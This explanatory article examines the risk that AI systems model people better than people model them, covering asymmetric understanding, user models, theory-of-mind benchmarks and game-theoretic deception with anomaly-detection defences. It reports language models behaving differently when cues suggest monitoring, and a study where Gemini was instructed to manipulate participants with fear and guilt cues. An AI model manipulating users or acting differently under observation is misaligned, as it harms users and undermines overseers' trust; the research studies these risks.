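# Risks if AI models human minds better than humans model AI minds

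## What does it mean for AI to model humans better than humans model AI?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) defines asymmetric understanding as a situation in which one party reliably anticipates how another will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier wrote the paper for the annual symposium of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He was concerned that AI agents, meaning AI systems that act with delegated authority, may learn how people think and react while people remain unable to work out what the agents will do. He presented this as an adverse scenario worth preparing for and left measuring any real gap to later research. Ann Saphir (2026), who covered the symposium for Reuters, found the central bankers there more occupied with nearer and more practical questions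 about AI.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a vast amount of text in which people describe, explain and argue with one another. Users, and often developers, have trouble explaining why a model gave a particular answer. If AI systems come to predict people much better than people predict AI systems, they could choose the argument, flattery or omission most likely to persuade a given person, who would have little chance of anticipating it.

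### Theory of mind and user models

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? A child who answers "in the basket" has kept track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. Children can do this by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994). Psychologists use the term "theory of mind", coined by David Premack and Guy Woodruff in 1978, for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict or explain what others do.

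AI researchers have since adopted both the term "theory of mind" and the Sally-Anne test. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the ability into two steps. An agent first decides whether a situation calls for modelling another mind, and how deeply, and then works out what that mind believes. Asking where Sally will look for her marble doesn't test the first step, because the wording shows that her beliefs matter. Ordinary conversation lacks that hint, so a system might answer such questions well and still fail to notice, unprompted, that the person it is helping has misunderstood something.

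Theory of mind concerns other minds in general. A chatbot may also hold information about the particular person it is talking to, and researchers call this a user model. It represents who the system takes the user to be. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may differ from who the user is.

Some user models are written notes. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, saves details from one conversation for use in later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved entries from data donated by 80 users. In 96% of cases, it found no explicit request from the user to save anything, and 52% of the entries contained psychological information. One recorded that the user feared failure, particularly over major career decisions.

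A language model can also represent its user in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations, and the best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they altered the activations to set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available.

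The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, and they leave open whether Llama has a user model. Language models playing assigned roles wrote the conversations, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) showed that a classifier using only surface wording and no language model recovers the same four attributes 92 to 98% of the time. A probe could score as well just by picking up vocabulary. The flight example is more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the internal state and the answer changed with it.

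### What counts as understanding

Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a question: a person or machine understands something well enough for that question if adding more correct detail to their representation of the world would not change their answer. A commuter who knows the timetable understands the bus service well enough to decide when to leave home, because learning how the engine works would not change the decision. The commuter would need to know more than the timetable to predict what will happen when the city closes a bridge.

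In the formal version, a question fixes a quantity *a* to determine, a set *I* of interventions under which the answer must stay valid, and a tolerance *ε* within which two answers count as the same. A representation *M* amounts to understanding if, for every correct refinement *M′* of it and every intervention *i* in *I*,

‖*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)‖ ≤ *ε*.

Predicting well under fixed conditions is therefore not enough when the question involves changing those conditions. Evidence can refute a claim to understand something but can never prove it, because a later refinement might overturn the answer. The definition does not involve consciousness or feeling.

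For a given class of questions, understanding between two parties is asymmetric when the first understands how the second will respond to the relevant situations, but the second's best available representation of the first does not provide the same understanding. The first party need not know everything the second knows; Brunnermeier considers that stricter condition and drops it as too demanding. But the first party must understand something about the second. An erratic black box that baffles everyone does not meet this definition because it understands nothing, and neither do two trading programs that cannot predict each other, because neither understands the other.

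Economists have long studied a more tractable problem, asymmetric information. The seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing and the buyer does not. But both know what a gearbox is and roughly what a new one costs, so an inspection or a warranty can solve most of the problem. In Brunnermeier's example, two traders disagree about the next interest-rate decision, but each knows exactly what the other means by a rise. They share a model of the world and have different information about its current state. Players in a game also share a model when one reasons a step further than the other, since both know the rules and the payoffs. Under asymmetric understanding, the two sides have different models of the world and the decision rule is hidden, so an audit may yield records that the auditor cannot interpret.

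### Move 37 and aspirin

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. The move's value became clear only later, and it contributed substantially to AlphaGo's win. Brunnermeier treats this as a temporary case of asymmetric understanding, because AlphaGo's valuation of the position was sound while the experts' best explanation of the move was wrong. The asymmetry ended when the experts understood the move's logic and could translate it into human terms, which happened too late to help Lee in that game.

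Experts misread AlphaGo, which fits one half of the definition. The other half requires the better-placed party to understand its counterpart's responses, and Brunnermeier credits AlphaGo only with understanding Go. The program combined tree search with learned estimates of which moves and positions were good, so it could win by valuing the board correctly, without any special insight into Lee. An AI system can be far better than people at a subject, and opaque to them, without modelling them well.

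Brunnermeier contrasts this case with aspirin. The drug went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned what it did from clinical observation and statistics. Scientists did not find a deeper explanation of how it works until 1971, and that explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. By his test, society had already understood aspirin for the questions that mattered. Its effects are stable, and it does not "adapt, strategize, or fabricate evidence about itself".

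On this account, the fact that a system is hard to explain is not enough to infer asymmetric understanding. A spam filter whose workings nobody can trace may be as unproblematic as aspirin if it continues to perform well. The problem arises when a system changes its behaviour in response to the people checking it, because a good record under observation is then a poorer guide to its later behaviour. Brunnermeier cites controlled tests in which language models behaved differently when cues suggested that someone was monitoring them. Researchers designed those tests to provoke the behaviour, and he notes that they show it can occur but not how common it is in ordinary use.

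### Why a gap could arise, and where it might stop

Brunnermeier expects a gap mainly because of the training data. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, and much of that writing comes from institutions that have to document and explain what they do. Central banks publish their reasoning, and courts publish judgments. Individuals also give advice and recount their quarrels online. People who want to learn how a language model arrives at its answers have no comparable record to study.

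Training can also take a system away from human precedent. AlphaGo learned first from human expert games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with only the rules and a learning and search method that people had designed, and it surpassed the earlier system after three days. Human experts may not recognise the strategies that this kind of training produces.

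Humans have trouble modeling AI because developers write a model's training procedure rather than its decision rule, and training sets a very large number of parameters. Engineers can record every input, activation and output, but they often cannot use that record to explain accurately what caused a complex decision. If a model rejects a loan application, for example, current methods may show which inputs influenced the decision, or what change would have reversed it, without revealing the mechanism that produced it. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help because its explanation is another output, and someone has to test whether it matches the computation behind the decision.

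This advantage is not general, because people have tacit, current, local and private knowledge that training data may not contain. A foreman knows which two crew members will not work together, and a family knows which subjects it avoids at dinner. A model trained on the whole internet may predict how the average reader will respond to an argument and still misjudge a particular one. It is unclear how long this limit will last, because people reveal some of this knowledge when they talk to models. For example, the user whose fear of failure ended up in ChatGPT's memory had presumably not published it anywhere.

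### Which humans?

The comparison depends heavily on whose "best available representation" of an AI system counts. Someone chatting with an assistant on a phone sees little beyond its replies. Chen and colleagues note that such users form "folk theories" of how the system works, and that the tools for analysing a model's behaviour require time and expertise that lay users lack. A developer can run the same model thousands of times, vary the input and inspect the activations. The developer may be quite good at predicting behaviour that surprises the user, but still be unable to explain it fully.

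Society as a whole can do better than either. Under Brunnermeier's definition, a society has collective understanding if its members' partial representations jointly pass his test and institutions that each member can justifiably trust connect those representations. For example, a patient who takes aspirin knows almost nothing about clinical trials but relies on doctors, statisticians and regulators who understand them. This trust is justified if each part has at least one member who understands it, and if institutions can evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. The scenario in his paper is the extreme one, in which AI exceeds even this pooled understanding. An experiment in which ordinary users fail to predict their chatbot would be far from sufficient to show that.

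In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, his response to the paper at Jackson Hole, the economist Raghuram Rajan (2026) asked whether the contest is really between humans and AI, or between two groups of humans who both have AI. People who use one AI system to check another may understand the second system much better than people working unaided. But a customer might face a company with a strong model and good data, and the gap would then be between two groups of people.

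Rajan also asked whether humans are any easier to explain than AI. The financial system already uses capital, collateral and margin requirements to manage the risk from counterparties whose reasoning is hidden, and he doubted that AI makes the problem different in kind. This is a good argument against treating opacity as new, but it does less to address the worry about asymmetry. Borrowers and lenders are about equally opaque to each other, and collateral works because the lender can predict that a borrower will try hard to keep a house. Whether AI systems predict people better than people predict AI systems is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by domain.

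### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a man wants his sister to take the train to a wedding instead of driving. He might show her that the train is cheaper and an hour faster, which is rational persuasion. He might tell her that their mother will lie awake worrying and that a considerate daughter would not put her through it, which is manipulation. Or he might say that the motorway is closed when he knows it is open, which is deception.

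*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence intended to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can scrutinise. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, and deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

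Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential view, that manipulation is always hidden influence, fits misdirection well, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Looking only for covert influence would miss such cases, and looking only for false statements would miss even more. It is safer to count influence as manipulation if it works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement.

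Modelling a person well is different from persuading or manipulating them. A false countdown on a booking site pressures every visitor without modelling any of them, and a leaflet with accurate prices can persuade a stranger. A tutor may model a pupil in great detail only to explain fractions at the right level. High scores on false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne task are therefore evidence only about modelling. If someone changes their mind after talking to an AI system, that is evidence of persuasion in the broad sense, but a researcher must also examine how the influence worked before calling it manipulation. To show that the system's model of the person caused the change, the researcher needs a further experiment that varies what the system knows about the person and holds everything else fixed.

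Akbulut and colleagues measured two of these things side by side in experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, finance or health question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one answer. Others read static cards that leaned one way. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another only the goal. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one such cue with the instruction, compared with 8.8% without it. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on most outcomes, with no significant difference between the two. In the health experiments, however, the model with the instruction reversed more people's initial preferences than the cards or the model without it.

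## Why does the player with the shallower model lose?

In simulated games, researchers can isolate the effect of modelling another mind because they control exactly what each player represents about the other. When the players' interests conflict, the player with the less sophisticated model of its opponent tends to lose and may never learn why.

### Levels of modelling

A tourist is haggling over a rug. If he walks off whenever the price is above $100, he is only reacting. A seller who works out the tourist's limit from the prices he refuses is modelling someone who reacts. A shrewder tourist models the seller's model of him. He knows that the seller is watching, so he tries to seem poorer than he is by refusing a price he would happily pay.

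An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of such layers it can represent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) start counting at −1 in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. An agent at level −1 reacts, and treats everyone else as part of its surroundings. An agent at level 0 assumes that others are at level −1 and infers what they want from what they do. An agent at level 1 assumes that others are at level 0, so it represents what they want and what they believe, including what they believe about it.

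These levels belong to a mathematical framework that Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi set out in 2005, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent cannot see the whole state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and revises those probabilities as it acts and observes. The interactive version adds the other agent to the things it is uncertain about. That other agent has a type

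θ = (ψ, *b*),

where ψ is its persona, chiefly what it wants, and *b* is what it believes. An agent at depth *k* assigns probabilities only to types at depth *k* − 1. When it sees the other agent take an action *a*, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) × P(θ).

A type gains probability if the action was more likely under it than under the other types. The beliefs of a type at depth *k* − 1 are probabilities over types at depth *k* − 2, and so on down to depth −1, where an agent has no model of anyone.

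The shallower player goes wrong because its list of possible opponent types is too short. A level-0 agent has only level −1 types on its list. Leaving out a level-1 opponent gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the agent divides the total among the types on its list and can become almost certain of a wrong one.

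A level-0 agent cannot add level-1 types to its list of possible opponents. A level-1 opponent has a complete model of the level-0 agent, so to represent that opponent, the level-0 agent would have to represent itself, including its current beliefs about the opponent, which it is still trying to work out. Alon and colleagues treat this as a paradox of self-reference and say the limit applies to all recursive models of this kind. A shallow agent might occasionally guess a deeper one's intentions correctly, but it cannot do so in general. If it moves up to level 2, it can model a level-1 opponent but not a level-3 one.

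### A generous first offer

Alon and colleagues use a repeated ultimatum game to show what a player can lose by having the shallower model. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. Otherwise, neither gets anything that round.

The receiver is at level 0 and believes it faces one of three level −1 senders. One makes offers at random. The other two, called threshold senders, try to keep as much as possible and differ only in the smallest share they will settle for, a tenth for one and half for the other. Threshold senders open with offers close to nothing and raise them when the receiver refuses. The receiver should therefore refuse a threshold sender's low offers until they improve, but accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't affect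 the next offer.

A level-1 sender can predict all this. It does best against a receiver that accepts any offer, so it tries to look random by opening with a fairly high offer that a threshold sender would rarely make.

A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with probability 1/11, or about 9%. A threshold sender favours the offers that pay it most. Under the paper's settings, the probability that it opens with an offer *x* is proportional to e^(−10*x*), whatever its threshold. Suppose the receiver starts by giving each of the three types a probability of one third.

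| Opening offer | Chance from a random sender | Chance from a threshold sender | Receiver's new probability that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 63% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.43% | 91% |

After one offer of 0.5, an even split, the receiver assigns a probability of 0.091 ÷ (0.091 + 2 × 0.0043), or about 0.91, to a false belief.

The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver doesn't find a run of low offers suspicious, because a random sender is as likely to produce that run as any other sequence of the same length. In the simulations, the receiver went on believing through all 12 rounds that the sender was probably random. On average, a sender with a threshold of a tenth kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of half kept 70% more.

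Nobody in this game lies. Every offer is real, and the receiver reasons correctly from the list it has. The sender's conduct would still count as deception under Google DeepMind's definition, because the sender deliberately causes a false belief. Alon and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier work on bargaining, where buyers feigned interest in an item they did not want so that the seller would lower the price of the one they did.

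The sender does have a large advantage, because it knows the receiver's list of types, its decision rule and even how random its choices are. A real adversary would have to estimate these, and if its model of the receiver were deep but inaccurate, it might waste its generous first offer.

Their other game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. The players play either Game A or Game B, chosen at random, for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column at the same time. Each number is the amount the column player pays the row player.

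| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which game it is in, but the column player does not and can learn only from the row player's choices, because the payoffs stay hidden until the end. In Game A, a level −1 row player that knows the game picks the top row, which has the higher average payoff. A level-0 column player sees this, infers Game A and picks Middle, which gives the row player a payoff of zero.

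A level-1 row player in Game A bluffs by picking the bottom row. A column player that falls for the bluff infers Game B and picks Left, which would lose it nothing in Game B but loses it 4 points in Game A. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points. But a level-2 column player expects the bluff, reads the bottom row as a sign of Game A and picks Right, which wins it 2 points a round. The level-1 player cannot represent an opponent that sees through its bluff, so it treats these choices as noise and keeps losing.

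### Noticing that something is wrong

A player cannot identify an opponent that is missing from its list of possible opponents, but it can notice that nobody on the list would behave as this opponent does. Alon and colleagues compare this to a parasite that gets into an ant colony by looking like an ant. Guards fooled by its appearance could still notice that it eats but never works.

Their defence adds two checks to the receiver's ordinary reasoning. The receiver simulates many games against each type of sender it knows and checks whether the offers it has seen are typical of that type. It compares whole sequences of offers using gzip, a file-compression program. Random offers compress poorly, so if a supposedly random sender keeps repeating one low offer, its offers compress too well to be typical. The receiver also checks whether its total winnings fall within the range expected against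 that type. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

Once the receiver has ruled out every type of opponent, it stops trying to work out what its opponent wants and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game it refuses every further offer, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The refusals hurt the receiver as well as the sender, but a deeper sender can predict them by simulating the receiver, so the threat limits what the sender tries.

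The defence made the ultimatum game fairer by forcing the level-1 sender to vary its offers and let the receiver win a plausible amount, though the sender still posed as random. At one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But some settings left the receiver worse off, cutting its reward by more than half when it faced the sender with the low threshold. The sender that had to keep half would engage only when the checks were lax.

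The result was clearer in the zero-sum game, where Alon and colleagues gave the defence to the level-1 row player that the level-2 column player had been exploiting. It could not check its winnings because payoffs were hidden, but the column player's choices were unusual enough to trigger the alarm. The row player then fell back on minimax, choosing the row whose worst outcome is least bad. In Game A that is the top row, the honest choice. The column player's best reply was then the column with zero payoffs, so both players finished with zero.

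False alarms cost the receiver money. When the sender really was random, strict settings led the receiver to classify it as an impostor and refuse its offers for the rest of the game. A random sender does not respond to refusals, so the receiver gave up money without deterring anyone. The alarm can also go off because the receiver's assumptions about ordinary senders were slightly wrong, or because the receiver is winning more than it expected. Alon and colleagues liken an oversensitive alarm to paranoia. If the alarm is too lax, however, a deeper opponent can calculate where the limit lies and stay just inside it. No single setting worked best against all three kinds of sender.

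They suggest running a similar check on a language model's output to flag text that does not fit its context and block users who exploit the model to manipulate people, but they have not tested this. Unlike most people, the receiver in the ultimatum game also has a running total of its winnings and a clear expectation of what that total should be. Someone who takes an assistant's advice about money, health and work for a year has no such figures to compare. A bank that logs every trade with an automated counterparty is much closer to the receiver's position.

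### How much is extra depth worth?

In theory there is no highest level, and a player at any level can lose to one a level above. How much this matters depends partly on how deeply people reason. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) estimates this from experiments. In one of them, everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random guesses, with an average of 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, and a player who follows this reasoning to its end picks zero. Groups typically average between 20 and 35, so a player who picks zero will usually lose to somebody who reasoned through fewer steps.

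Economists call this level-*k* reasoning. In the simplest version, a player who takes *k* steps assumes that everyone else takes *k* − 1. Camerer and colleagues assume instead that the player expects a mixture of people who take fewer steps, in roughly the right proportions. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted the results of many games. Camerer and colleagues count random players as step 0, while Alon and colleagues count them as level −1, so 1.5 steps is about halfway between level 0 and level 1 on Alon's scale. If that estimate is right, many people are shallow enough for a level-1 or level-2 opponent to exploit.

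The average number of steps of reasoning varies a good deal between groups. In the number-guessing game, the estimate was about 1 for a group of chief executives, 3 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists. In a version of the game where the equilibrium was 72, paying players four times as much roughly doubled the estimate. People seem able to reason further when they have the training or enough incentive.

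The same model also shows that the benefit of taking more steps runs out. If the average is 1.5 steps, a player who takes one step picks 33, while players who take two, three and four steps pick about 27, 24 and 23. Few people take that many steps, so knowing about them hardly changes the best guess. Camerer and colleagues note that once a player thinks enough steps ahead, taking another brings no benefit.

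*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) reports a similar limit in simulations of rock–paper–scissors, two variants with five moves, and a bidding game that required planning over several rounds. Zero-order agents predicted an opponent from her past moves. First-order agents also considered what they would do in her position, and second-order agents allowed for her doing the same with them. First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents one order below them. Third-order agents gained little more. They scored close to zero on average against second-order agents in the bidding game, and a fourth order helped only in particular circumstances.

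These agents were harder to fool than Alon's receiver. Each order gave them another prediction of the opponent's next move, and they compared these predictions with what she did. An agent could therefore fall back on a lower order when a higher one predicted badly, which may partly explain why agents without the third order did only slightly worse.

A player in any of these four games can also avoid being modelled by choosing at random. Random play averages zero whatever the opponent does, because there is no pattern to find. But people are poor at producing random sequences, and a player who randomises cannot exploit the opponent's patterns. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes the same trade-off in chess. The dominant approach was minimax, which assumes a perfect opponent, but researchers then realised that a program could do better by exploiting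 the weaknesses of real opponents.

The limit may also depend on how predictable the setting is. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij later simulated bargaining and found that higher-order reasoning helped more in changeable situations. When more features of the environment changed over time, agents without theory of mind had more trouble predicting others, and agents with it scored higher. Rock–paper–scissors may therefore be a poor guide to how much depth helps in a real negotiation, where circumstances change between meetings.

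### When deeper modelling helps both sides

An agent that could deceive its partner has no reason to do so if the two want the same thing. Wagner and colleagues point out that people can often manage cooperative tasks with very shallow modelling, because they can rely mostly on shared norms. Deeper modelling takes time and effort, and in a cooperative setting it can lead someone to suspect harm where there is none.

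Most dealings between people mix cooperation with competition. In *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015) had 27 students negotiate with software agents over coloured chips that each side needed to reach a goal on a board. Neither side knew the other's goal at the start. The students played 24 games. The software used zero-order, first-order and second-order reasoning for eight games each, and the students were unaware of the changes.

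Within a few rounds, the students' offers looked more like second-order reasoning when the software used it too. Negotiations with second-order agents also tended to end closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing, while those with first-order agents usually ended far from it. Neither the students nor the software systematically exploited the other.

The second-order agent did well by making its goal clear to its partner. It predicted that the partner would try to infer this goal from its offers, so it chose offers that revealed as much of the goal as possible, and the partner could then propose a trade that suited both. The sender in the ultimatum game also anticipates what the other side will infer, but does so to mislead. An AI system's depth of modelling is therefore a danger to its user mainly when the system has a goal that conflicts with the user's interests.

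### Playing from a different map

In all these games, both players understand the possible moves and payoffs in the same way, which may not be true in dealings with an AI system. Brunnermeier accepts that level-*k* players formally meet his definition of asymmetric understanding, but he says they differ in their thinking rather than their understanding. He argues that if AlphaGo had merely followed familiar human ideas about Go a few levels further, experts would have recognised the logic of move 37 as soon as they traced it.

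If an AI system does use a different map, reasoning more deeply may not help the people dealing with it. A level-2 receiver could see through Alon's level-1 sender because both agree on what an offer is. The extra level would help the receiver little if the sender chose offers based on something the receiver had never thought to consider. Albrecht and Stone make the related point that models of other agents can become very unreliable if they leave out the factors that drive those agents' decisions.

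The evidence of diminishing returns is also less reassuring in that case. In the 2013 simulations, third-order agents stopped gaining an advantage in games with at most five choices per turn, all known to both sides. A conversation has no fixed list of moves, and a system might gain by finding an argument or framing the other person has never encountered. It might not need recursive reasoning to find one, because an adversary can learn by trial and error which inputs produce which responses, as researchers have shown with human players.

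Alon's defence carries over better than extra depth because it doesn't require an account of how the opponent thinks. It does require a good idea of what normal behaviour looks like, and a system with a different map will often behave in ways that look abnormal but are harmless or even useful. An alarm tuned to expert play might well have gone off at AlphaGo's move 37. Anyone who stopped dealing with an AI system each time it surprised them would be well protected against manipulation but would lose much of the system's usefulness.

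## How well do AI systems do on tests of theory of mind?

Unlike the simulated players built by Alon and colleagues, language models are not programmed to do recursive modelling, so researchers have to test whether training has produced anything like it. Most use spectator tests, in which the model reads a story and answers questions about the characters. Others use interactive tests, in which the model plays against an opponent who responds to its moves.

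Leading models now answer many questions about stories roughly as well as adults do, and GPT-5 has beaten people at a simple strategic game. The models still lose track of who knows what more often than people do, and researchers disagree about whether good answers are enough to show a theory of mind.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them in training. GPT-4 solved 75% of them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, compare that to the performance of a child of about six. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models without anyone intending it.

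Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in 2023 that small changes to theory-of-mind tests could make AI systems fail them. In one standard task, a woman finds a closed bag full of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label, so she should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 often passed this version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it still attributed a false belief to the woman, even though she could see the popcorn.

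Pi and colleagues later studied why models failed Ullman's versions. Many of the errors went away when the story spelled out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann explain that this suggests the models misunderstood transparent bags rather than beliefs. This weakens the case that the models lack theory of mind, but it is less reassuring about their predictions, because a system that misjudges what people can see will also misjudge what they think.

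Street and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested much longer chains of belief, up to sixth order. By their count, "I think you believe it" is second-order. They wrote seven short stories with 140 true-or-false statements and collected 29,259 responses from people in Britain, each of whom judged one statement. At sixth order, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and people 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. At fifth order, people did better, scoring 98% to GPT-4's 82%.

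The human figures come from the majority answer to each statement. A majority is usually right more often than a typical person, so the comparison may have understated how well GPT-4 would do against one. GPT-4 was tested in January 2024, and several generations of models have come out since.

### Who was in the room?

By 2026 many of the older tests had become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled a wider set of more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task drawn mostly from psychology. Of the 22 models they tested, Llama 2, from 2023, got about half the questions right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max got more than 80%.

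The models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, and some of their worst results were on tasks that small children can do. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master relatively late. It scored only 62% on the See-Know Task, in which a model must judge whether someone's view of an object is enough for them to know about it. On questions about what another person perceives, the median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The human annotators had agreed on the answer to every one of these questions.

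Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in language. Their scores are better evidence that the models are weak at theory of mind than of why. The models had to reply at once with a single letter, which is a handicap on a question about what someone can see from the other side of a table. But GPT-5.1 drafted most of the questions, and the researchers revised or dropped those where its answer differed from the annotators'. If anything, that should have raised GPT-5.1's score, so its 62% is hard to dismiss as evidence of weakness.

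A model can also correctly predict what a person will do and still misunderstand what that person believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but give the wrong answer when asked where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. Bob doesn't know that she moved it, so he should assume that she also thinks it is in the box.

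To catch such errors, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, had models list the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories. They scored each list from 0 to 100, with penalties for omitting beliefs and for adding ones that did not belong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 62. The researchers then gave the models the beliefs to classify, for example as true or false, or as private or shared. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86% of these labels right. But the ten models scored only 56% to 75% when identifying who had access to a piece of information.

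Listing beliefs was a different skill from answering questions. Gemma 3 27B ranked second at listing beliefs but last of nine models on ordinary questions about the same stories.

The absolute scores in *OmniToM* depend heavily on the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged whether a model's list matched them. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking barely changed. Claude's lists scored only 73 against lists people had written for 21 other stories. A score of 62 therefore does not mean that Gemini missed 38% of what a person would have noticed.

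FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, uses conversations in which people come and go, so some of them miss part of what the others say. A strict measure gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question about who believes or knows a given fact. People scored 87.5% on this measure and GPT-4 scored 12.3%. A rerun in 2026 tested newer models on a fifth of the material. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%.

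The remaining errors included both overestimating and underestimating what people knew. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard Josue's story about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, though Josue told it before Nathaniel joined the conversation. In another case, GPT-5.5 left out a participant who had been present the whole time, apparently because he had never said outright that he knew the fact. Models did better when they had to choose between two statements of one person's belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something, while people scored about the same on both. The rerun used an AI grader, which the original test did not, and covered only a sample of the conversations, so the 20-point gap is approximate.

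*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) reports a similar weakness on stories newly generated by a program, which the models could not have memorised. Most models tracked the events in a story more accurately than they tracked the characters' beliefs about them.

This weakness would hinder an AI system that tried to mislead several people at once, because it would have to remember what each of them had heard. It matters less in a private conversation with one user, where everything the system has told them is in the transcript.

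### One model, two verdicts

Two studies from February 2026 tested the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reached opposite conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people on an adapted version of Strange Stories, a set of short tales psychologists use to test whether someone understands things such as white lies and sarcasm. The stories varied in how many useful clues they contained and whether they included distracting details. Older and smaller models did much worse when clues were scarce. GPT-4o stayed accurate throughout and did about as well as people even on the hardest versions.

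Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind is a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Someone who has one should be able to use it in unfamiliar settings and to infer the beliefs and desires behind an action.

In their first study, a man named Jason stands next to a box, about fifty steps from a basket. Each container may hold apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs, possibly wrong, about what is in each one, and he likes or dislikes each fruit. The researchers had GPT-4o predict which container he would open in all 243 combinations. Its predictions came closest to those of a formula that accounts for his beliefs, desires and the effort of the walk.

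The researchers then set the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the genres, action and romance, replace the fruit. Every case with the box and basket has an exact counterpart here, so a system that used one model of people for both should make matching predictions. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its inferences about what the character believed carried over fairly well, at 0.78, but its inferences about what he liked hardly carried over, at 0.18.

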